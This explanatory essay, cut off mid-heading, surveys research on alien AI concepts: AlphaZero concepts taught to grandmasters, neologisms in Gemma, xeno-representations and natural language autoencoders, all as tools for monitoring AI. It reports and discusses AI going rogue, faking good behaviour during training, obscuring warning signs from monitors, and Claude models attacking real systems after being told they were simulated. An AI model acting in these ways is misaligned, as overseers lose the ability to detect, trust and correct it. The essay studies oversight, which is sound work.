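Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, whereas Del Rivo expects physics to be the first area where an AI's concepts become alien. Both could be right at different times, if AI systems share today's physics until they discover something better. Del Rivo also describes specialised concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nothing in nature would lead a mind to the concept of a pawn unless it already had a reason to play chess. An AI that takes up activities of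 its own may invent many such concepts.

### What human text teaches

Language models have a reason to learn human concepts that a mind studying only nature would lack. They first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing, which requires some grasp of what people mean by "honest" or "helpful". Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns the concept of honesty early in training, so later training can use it. Carlsmith adds that interpretability researchers often find concepts in models that people recognise, but he warns of strong selection effects, since researchers who look for human concepts will mostly find those.

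The safety researcher known as Davidad makes a more ambitious version of this case in *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange on whether goodness is a natural abstraction. He argues that in practice the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning "basically all human concepts" and then correcting them. He thinks recent models have done this with goodness. His partner replies that neither humans nor language models have found any such abstraction, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Davidad grants that models still often try to deceive their users, and says his confidence returned partly through talking to them. Hours of conversation can't settle the matter, because a model that had only learned which moral talk impresses people would also impress him.

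Even if Davidad is right, correcting a concept can make reasoning harder to oversee. Once physicists had corrected the priest's concept of lightning, he could no longer follow their reasoning. Similarly, an AI that improved on the human concept of harm might approve plans that horrify people, who would need some way to tell whether the change was an improvement or a mistake.

Steven Byrnes doubts that the influence of human text will last. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that today's language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and only a little from reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. To illustrate, he supposes that a model's chance of writing a difficult proof correctly is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after learning to predict text, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning. That is about 156 doublings in the first stage and 8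 in the second. He says these numbers are guesses, and he expects the balance to shift if companies scale up reinforcement learning. He also predicts a later kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with motives, because he thinks models behave decently by imitating decent people. His argument applies less strongly to concepts, because a system that deals with people still has to predict them, and human concepts help with that. But the system might represent "permission" only as a fact about how people talk, and plan in other terms. A monitor that found the concept inside the system would then learn little about what the system would do.

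### How much strangeness is safe?

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AI systems are strange, and asks how much that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would pursue them until nothing people value was left. Carlsmith accepts this for a system that optimises the long-term future extremely hard, but thinks nobody should build one. He wants AI systems of intermediate ability that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue (for example, to deceive their operators or copy themselves to other computers). People could use these systems to make the next generation safer.

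An AI that only has to refuse bad options can tolerate more error in its concepts than one that has to choose the best possible future. Carlsmith compares refusal to image classification. Classifiers make some mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike their training data. Similarly, an AI's concept of "going rogue" doesn't have to match the human one in every imaginable case, as long as the concept leads the AI to refuse in the dangerous cases it actually faces.

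How much error is tolerable depends on whether the system is looking for exceptions. Suppose its concept misses 1 in 10,000 of the actions that people would call rogue. If it happens upon 100 opportunities for such actions during ordinary work, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

But if an AI system has a goal of its own and searches 100,000 rogue plans for one that its concept doesn't exclude, it will find about ten on average. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which is one reason he wants to avoid giving AI systems long-term goals beyond those that safe instruction-following requires.

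He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, and that his argument offers no extra protection against a system that fakes good behaviour during training. Relying on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power when their motives are alien seems "extremely dangerous" to him. If people have to do it at all, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

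## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the grandmasters who learned them

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and without any human text or games. According to Been Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, it beat Stockfish, the best chess engine of the time, after four hours of training. It can't have got human concepts by imitation, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. This favours Wentworth's view that different minds arrive at the same concepts, at least when they play the same game.

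The lightning analogy is about the concepts that people and machines don't share. Kim writes M for what machines know and H for what people know, so M − H is what only machines know. Kim worked with Schut, Tomašev and colleagues on *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), a study that first appeared in 2023. They searched AlphaZero for concepts in M − H and then tried to teach some of them to four of the best chess players in the world.

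### Finding a concept nobody has named

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to explore possible lines of play and selects the most promising one.

In place of the human labels that a probe needs, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences. From any position, the search produces one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Let z⁺_t be the network's activations at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻_t the activations after t moves of an inferior line. The method looks for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

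v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for every t.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 7, 5) and then (3, 8, 1), and the inferior line gives (4, 3, 5) and then (3, 2, 6). The weights (0, 1, 0) meet the condition, because 7 is more than 3 and 8 is more than 2. AlphaZero chose the line with more of whatever the second number represents. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

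The search for v doesn't require anyone to know beforehand what v means or suspect that it exists. Probes do have that requirement, which is why the analogy's recognition premise held almost literally for them. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates the method to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind the diamond vault.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. The Elo scale rates chess players by their results, and a 75-point lead means that the stronger version would score about 61 percent against the weaker. AlphaZero acquired the concepts behind such disagreements late, when it was already far better than people.

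### Two filters

Many of the candidates were either familiar concepts or patterns that fitted only one position. The first filter kept only the candidates that another network could learn. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions that exemplified it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. They trained this student to match the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come just from having a stronger teacher. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

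The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, and computed from each collection a set of basic directions in the activations. They then tried to rebuild v out of k directions from each set. If E_H(k) is the error that remains with the directions from human games, and E_A(k) the error with those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

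N(k) = E_H(k) − E_A(k).

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter compares games, which show only what people played, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom get the chance to use it. Many of the 97.6 percent of concepts that were rejected were probably noise, so that figure isn't the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people couldn't learn. But the rejects would also include any real concept that a weaker copy of AlphaZero failed to learn from examples, and an overseer would probably find those the hardest.

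### Four world champions

Each of the four grandmasters had won a world title in classical or blitz chess. They first chose a move in each of 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles along with the lines AlphaZero preferred. Finally they solved new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The researchers never named or defined a concept, or revealed which puzzles shared one.

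| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper prints a gain of 6 for the fourth player, but the puzzle counts give about 9.)

Together the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lessons and 24 out of 51 after. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Kim says coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching players this strong one new thing, so by that standard the lessons worked quickly.

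The individual results vary in weight. If teaching made no difference, and the first player's five correct answers fell at random among the 24 puzzles, the chance that all five would come in the second dozen is

C(12, 5) / C(24, 5) = 792 / 42,504 ≈ 2 percent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k puzzles out of n. By the same reasoning, a gain at least as large as the third player's would turn up about a third of the time.

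Even if the grandmasters' improvement was real, they may have learned to look for strange moves rather than learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. A comparison would have been more convincing. They compared the student network with students trained on random positions, but they had no such control for the grandmasters. They could have added one by having players study AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before the final test.

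### A bishop that moves twice

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster used White's ninth move to put a bishop on e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had picked, so White seems to have wasted a move.

A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen and gets only a knight and a bishop for it. On the scale that players learn as beginners, White has given up 9 points for 6. People usually sacrifice a queen to force checkmate or some other immediate gain, but here White goes on developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn were still on its original square, White would be losing.

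A grandmaster called the idea clever because it provokes a weakness. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. A player explained that it stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". So the players could explain each move in ordinary chess terms once they had seen how the game continued.

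Stating what the puzzles have in common was harder. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. They also measured which known concepts tend to occur with it, and found connections with controlling space and recapturing pieces. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) call these concepts alien but learnable and propose giving them new names.

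The player who studied this concept went from none correct out of four to two out of four. That is some evidence of learning, but it doesn't show what the player learned. The rules "provoke a weakness before you attack" and "expect an odd-looking quiet move" would both have helped. Like Quine's linguist translating "gavagai", the player has a rule that fits the examples so far, and nobody can write down AlphaZero's rule for comparison.

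### Could a grandmaster monitor AlphaZero?

Suppose a sponsor forbids AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen and hires one of the four champions to watch. On move 9 AlphaZero, playing White, moves its bishop to g5. A monitor that checks for queen sacrifices would classify this move as harmless, but a player who had learned the concept might recognise the provocation and raise an alarm four moves before White leaves the queen to be taken.

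The experiment doesn't establish that a player could do this. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's move, while a monitor sees the move and has to work out the idea behind it, which may well be easier. But every puzzle illustrated one of the chosen concepts, so the players couldn't raise a false alarm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 moves use the concept, and a trained player recognises half of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The sponsor would get 5 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

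*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a better test for this purpose. A person predicts whether a particular machine concept applies to a new chess position, and researchers compare the prediction with the value they compute from the machine. For AlphaZero, they would compute that value using the weights v.

A program could also use those weights to do part of the monitoring. It could calculate v·z as AlphaZero plays and raise an alarm when the concept becomes active, so nobody would need to spot it by eye. The program would do the job of the clerk who applies the fifth label on the priests' monitor, and the grandmaster would explain what the alarm means and whether it matters.

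A simpler method would be enough for the sponsor's rule, though. The line AlphaZero prefers already includes the loss of the queen, which a program can detect by counting queens. An overseer needs the concept when the harm lies beyond the moves AlphaZero has searched, or when the harm is harder to define than the loss of a queen.

Chess made the teaching easier than it may be in other fields. AlphaZero's move is almost certainly better than a grandmaster's, so it can serve as the correct answer, and anyone who doubts it can play the position out. AlphaZero also had no incentive to mislead anyone, because its training rewarded only the results of games, and the researchers chose the examples. A system that knew people were learning to recognise warning signs from its behaviour might obscure those signs.

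After Kim's talk, an audience member objected that, however much people learn, the concepts left over could still matter for safety. Kim agreed that M and H will never be the same. She said people don't have time to learn all of M, so they have to choose which parts to study. An overseer would have to choose before knowing which unfamiliar concepts are dangerous.

### Explaining other engines

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different chess network. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The best probes detected the concepts with up to about 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues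 conclude that the network drifts towards alien representations as it gets closer to choosing a move.

There are more ordinary explanations. The late layers may only need to encode the chosen move, not the considerations that led to it. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe read a whole layer at once and generally scored lowest, which suggests that the probes had too few training examples. Failing to find human concepts in the late layers also doesn't show that those layers contain new ones.

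More important for monitoring, Lomasov and colleagues also found that probes trained on standard chess were less accurate for every concept when tested on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. For knight outposts, strong squares from which enemy pawns can't drive a knight away, the best probe's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent. The network plays much worse at Chess960, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, a monitor that works on familiar cases can become less reliable when the setting changes, even if the concept stays the same.

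Language models could perhaps explain engines' moves to people. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight of them why Stockfish rates one move above another. They gave each model positions that followed the better move and positions that followed a weaker one, and asked it to write a motif, a short program that returns "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. They tested the motifs on new positions of both kinds, and on positions where White or Black had started with the better move but later lost the advantage. These last cases resemble the lightning rod that stops a foot above the cellar floor. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on the three groups.

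Most motifs failed, including one that Black has a pawn on d6, which was true in the good positions but also after the mistake. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent, but reached 29.6 percent with a method named BinProp. In BinProp, a model first builds a collection of motifs that occur more often in winning than in losing positions, and a program then picks those that best fit the case.

The models often had a suitable concept and failed to select it, so this probably isn't a vocabulary gap. Many of the motifs in the BinProp collections were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops. Using the test answers to pick the best motif that any of the eight models offered for each position would have given a score of 66 percent.

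Fifteen titled players then compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred BinProp's in about 60 percent of 232 choices, but the margin of error included an even split. Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning. An explanation could therefore be sound chess advice and still be wrong about why Stockfish chose the move.

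People can also learn from a machine without anyone extracting its concepts. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that its developers thought a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have since improved by breaking with traditional strategies. But Kim says they still don't know how to generalise that move. Studying a machine can therefore make players better without enabling them to predict what it will do next.

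*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a similar standard for machines that make scientific discoveries. It calls a machine learner "ultra-strong" if it communicates what it has learned in a form that measurably improves people's own performance. The strongest test would be whether scientists could then solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. The grandmasters took a test of this kind, but their answers were marked against AlphaZero's. Scientists could check their answers by experiment, without relying on the machine being right, though the results might take years.

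## New words for machine concepts, and whether some cannot be translated

The grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's puzzles but had no word for it. Hewitt and colleagues think AI is hard to understand in large part because we lack the words, and they propose making new ones. These would name both human concepts that machines should learn and machine concepts that people should learn.

A new word for a machine concept can be safer than a borrowed one. In 2017 OpenAI reported that the activation of a single unit in a neural network roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever they call sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has checked.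 The priests' monitor had only old labels, so it counted insulation as ritual purity.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each piece of text, or token. To add a word, researchers add a token whose embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's. They put the new token into many prompts, and pair each prompt with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts only the new embedding, until the model favours the responses that show the concept. When a prompt leaves out the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

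Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a small language model from Google. When they asked it for answers of 400 to 600 words, or of 600 to 1,000, it missed the target on every test instruction. They then replaced "ensure" in the request with a new token trained on 700 instructions, and many more answers fell within the limits. Some of the extra length was padding, such as a troubleshooting section in a tiramisu recipe on too much and too little mascarpone.

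A second word taught Gemma to vary its answers. The test was to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds the number within ten tries with probability

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69 percent.

Gemma's guesses were heavily skewed toward 5 and 7, so even with 100 tries it had only about a 20 percent chance of guessing the number, close to the 2/9 chance that the number was one of those two. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied more and it needed far fewer tries.

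In both experiments people taught a human concept to a machine, but an overseer needs to learn the machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues made a start with a word for Gemma's concept of a good response. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-rated responses. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma rates nearly everything 4.

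The responses themselves are more informative. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often rated refusals lowest. Someone who expected a bad recipe, such as one with too much salt, would have learned something about Gemma's standards. The word also worked with "not", although nobody had trained it for that use.

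### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also asked models to explain the new words they had learned. They trained a word on one-sentence answers, then asked a later version of Gemma for ten synonyms. The output included a made-up claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" among the synonyms.

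Despite this apparent failure, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a larger Google model that had never encountered the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that people would think unrelated to another but that has the same effect on a model. Someone who saw one AI system ask another for "a lack answer" would probably not guess that this meant a short one. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the two neologism papers, says that "lack" captured the terse tone of the training answers better than "single-sentence" did. Anyone can recognise terseness, so a glossary would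 be enough for an overseer to understand the word. The word's success with Gemini is also less surprising than it looks, because Google builds Gemma from the research behind Gemini.

The researchers turned the accident into a general test, *plug-in evaluation*. They put the model's description where the new word used to be and measure how far the model's behaviour moves towards the training examples. If b is the model's usual score on some measure, t the score of the training answers and x the score with the description, the share of the gap it closes is

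(x − b) / (t − b).

For "lack", the share of the gap closed is (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65 percent. Not every odd word works. Gemma also offered "text" and "record" as synonyms for a word trained on one-sentence answers. "Text" closed 60 percent of the gap, but "record" closed none.

A single word can't convey much, so Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about each new word and had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap closed by the new word, this longer description and the best synonym.

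| Concept in the training answers | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
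| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some of the strangest synonyms may come from the starting embeddings, which the researchers copied from "accurate" for the first three concepts and from "single" for the other four. Gemma then produced "solitary" and "lone" as synonyms for the habit of saying "like", and "small" and "tiny" for wrong answers. These words are easier to connect with "single" than with the concepts, so a synonym can be puzzling even if people would understand the concept.

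A description can also pass the test and still mislead. The description for wrong answers closed 127 percent of the gap, which means that a judge model rated the results as even more incorrect than the training answers. Its instructions to Gemma were to reply with random words or characters, break off sentences and make spelling mistakes. But the training answers came from a prompt for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. An overseer who believed the description would watch for gibberish and might miss false answers that were fluently written.

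The description of the "like" habit failed more clearly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini relied on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies, not on anything Gemma said about the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned. It suggests that they may do worse on tasks less closely tied to particular words.

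One concept in the study is closer to a machine's own. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer. People can define this property and a program can measure it, but a reader can't see it in a text. Gemma produced such answers 28 percent of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67 percent of the time when it contained the trained word. An overseer could use the word successfully without knowing what the answers have in common.

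In both studies, the researchers prevented the models from writing the new words. So far, then, people can use neologisms to instruct models, but a monitor would need the model to write the word whenever the concept plays a part in its reasoning.

### Teachable, very long or untranslatable

Missing words would be a minor problem if people could always describe a machine's concept in the words they have. In their original proposal, Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, though the description could be cumbersome, as if English had no word for "house" and speakers had to describe one every time. They also expect the vocabulary gap to widen as machines overtake people, because people can't yet explain how to do things beyond their own abilities.

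How serious this is for an overseer depends on the concept. It may be unfamiliar but teachable, as some of AlphaZero's seem to be. It may be translatable only in a description too long for anyone to have time to read. Or it may be untranslatable, so that no amount of description or study would help.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start, as Kim does, with the concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these with effort, or with a good translation or explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term *alien concept* for those that remain "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. The word "effectively" makes the definition slightly unclear, since it could also cover concepts whose translations are merely too long to use.

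Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, and they state this hope as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence in a certain class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form and leave others to define the class.

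They do offer an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can understand any other such mind. But simulating is easier than understanding. Nagel's people with a mental age of nine could perhaps work through a physicist's calculation one sum at a time without knowing what charge is.

The weak form would also leave the worry raised after Kim's talk, that the part people can't understand may be the dangerous part.

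### Gloobish

A machine's output can look familiar and still be hard to interpret. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and the bank can show her only the network's training history and a long series of sums. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) go further and argue that an AI's outputs, even those in English, could have *alien content*, a meaning that no human sentence has.

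In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and much else, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor could be a disease, known or unknown, or a cause that fits none of the categories people use. Even then, people would know it was a property that some things have and others lack, and they might learn to recognise it from examples.

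In another example, an AI makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods until the maps mix distance, time and politics and none of the symbols means anything by itself. People might no longer recognise the results as maps. Cappelen and Dever don't think Davidson's argument rules this out, partly because his method of interpretation starts from a speaker's beliefs and desires, and an AI may have neither.

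They see two ways to communicate anyway. In *bridging*, people find a concept of their own that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so their meanings differ, but a listener who treats one as the other will rarely go wrong. The priest who thinks of a charged jar as restless with a spirit is bridging. In *integration*, people adopt the machine's concept. They might coin "gloobish" for the factor that shortens lives, and the word could mean two things.

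"Gloobish" could mean "has whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes". This is easy to arrange, and health officials could use the word at once to keep people away from gloobish places. But they couldn't predict which places would become gloobish next, or tell a faulty light from a real change. The word could also come to mean the factor itself, as "electricity" did for Putnam's imagined listener beside Franklin. Cappelen and Dever want this second kind of meaning but aren't sure how people would get it from a machine. Deferring to an expert may work partly because people believe the expert knows more than they do, and an AI may not be capable of knowing anything.

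The same problem affects any rule against harming people. If an AI had no concept of harm, its developers would have to find the nearest concept it did have and check whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept applies to. Cappelen and Dever argue only that such cases are possible, and they don't identify an existing system with alien content.

### More properties than sentences

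Pierucci and colleagues try to show how many concepts of this kind could exist. They use *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept, and *xeno-interpretability* for the study of such distinctions.

Pierucci and colleagues treat a property of a network's internal state as the set of possible states that have it. An idealised network has infinitely many states, so by a theorem of Cantor's it has more properties than there are finite sentences in any language, and some properties must lack a description. For real networks, which have finitely many states, they argue instead that some properties can be described only at impractical length.

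A tiny network shows how this works. Ten units that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A property answers yes or no for each state, so there are

2^1,024 ≈ 10³⁰⁸

properties. A language with 50,000 words has

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

strings of twenty words, most of them nonsense. Even if every string described a different property, only about one property in 10²¹⁴ would have a description that short.

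Longer descriptions solve the problem for a network this small. There are enough 66-word strings to give each property its own, and a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, which fits on a page, specifies any property completely. But the lists become unmanageable for larger networks. With 300 such units, a list would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and large language models have thousands of units in each layer.

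But the count includes every property a network could have, whether or not the network uses it. A lock with ten switches also has 1,024 states and 10³⁰⁸ properties, but the only one it uses is whether the switches match the combination, which people easily understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept this point, saying that most properties are arbitrary divisions or noise, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people lack concepts for.

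Any property a network can pick out has a finite description, because the network's own parameters specify what it computes. Suppose the ten units feed into a single further unit, which multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Across all possible weights and thresholds, this unit can pick out fewer than 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰⁸ properties, and ten weights and a threshold describe each of those exactly. A larger network can pick out more, but its description may run to billions of numbers and mean nothing to a reader. Counting properties can't show whether a shorter, more meaningful description exists.

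Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument from the selection effect that Carlsmith also warns about. They add that researchers usually credit even methods that start without labels for finding structures that people can name. The many familiar concepts in published results are therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar ones are rare.

They also suggest where alien concepts might come from. In experiments they cite, AI agents trained together on a shared task developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. Such training rewards whatever helps the agents coordinate, whether or not people can understand it. However, a code that is hard to interpret can still carry an ordinary message, as "lack" did.

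### Using a representation before anyone understands it

Pierucci and colleagues separate *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it, so researchers can work with one they don't understand. To identify a representation, researchers show that the same internal structure recurs across many prompts and that changing it has consistent effects. They might strengthen it or set it to a neutral value, and compare the results with those of equally large changes in random directions. They should then repeat the test on new data, because a search through enough structures will find some that seem important by chance. Interpretation can come later or not at all. A structure becomes a candidate xeno-representation if it stays stable through these tests but every attempt to label it gives a poor or inconsistent result.

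The examples are all hypothetical, and some are much stranger than others. An "echoid" makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is pointless to a human but easy to describe. Another structure responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, a legal exception and a late twist in a computer program. "Upset expectations" roughly covers these cases, but the model's own grouping might be more exact. The strangest examples are structures spread over many layers, which researchers could recognise only by their effects and relations to other structures.

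A monitor could use any of these that predicted bad behaviour. Suppose an unnamed structure is active in 200 of 10,000 test runs, and the system breaks its rules in 60 of those runs and in 10 of the other 9,800. An alarm tied to the structure would catch 60 of the 70 violations and raise 140 false alarms. If suppressing the structure prevented most of those 60 violations, and suppressing random directions did not, developers would have good reason to think the structure helped cause them.

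Like the goat test, such an alarm gets around the premise that a monitor recognises danger only through concepts it has.

The closest real case in the paper involves familiar concepts. In 2026 Anthropic investigated tests in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems after evaluators told them that everything was simulated. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation as contrary evidence accumulated, and making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. Pierucci and colleagues say the case isn't evidence of a xeno-representation, but it does show why a monitor might want to measure the model's internal state as well as read its words.

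An alarm of this kind still depends on human concepts, because somebody had to recognise the 70 violations. It can't warn of a harm that nobody notices in testing. Like the health officials with the red light, the people who run the alarm know what the structure accompanied in past tests. But without knowing what the structure represents, they can't say in which new situations the alarm will stop working.

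## Natural language autoencoders: putting a model's internal states into English

When an alarm is tied to an unnamed structure, the overseer can't tell what set it off. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May 2026, presents a method for describing activations in English and measuring how much each description leaves out. If an activation can be recovered from its English description, it seems not to depend much on concepts that English lacks.

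### From numbers to text and back

An autoencoder turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is English text. The method uses three copies of one language model.

1. The *target model* reads some text, and researchers record its activation for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbalizer* receives this activation where it would normally receive the embedding of a word, and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens.
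3. The *reconstructor* sees only the explanation and estimates the activation.

Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation, h, and the rebuilt one, ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, so explanations that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − average(|h − ĥ|²) / average(|h − h̄|²),

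where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. They trained both models on these guesses, which typically brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps.

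The FVE fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues condensed finished explanations to two or three sentences, but longer explanations don't necessarily score much higher. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder using only the last of the usual three paragraphs, and it reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full text. The last paragraph describes the most recent token. Earlier experiments had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing both of the others barely affects it. A good score may therefore depend mostly on that token, and much less on the broader themes that interest an overseer.

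*Sparse autoencoders*, an older tool, also rebuild activations from a code, but their code is a short list of directions from a large learned dictionary. Training doesn't name these directions, so a person or a model has to label each one by finding what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) partly automates this step by training language models to write labels from the directions alone. A direction that nobody can label well may be an alien concept. A natural language autoencoder has no unlabelled directions, so it must put such a concept into words or leave it out.

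### Editing an explanation

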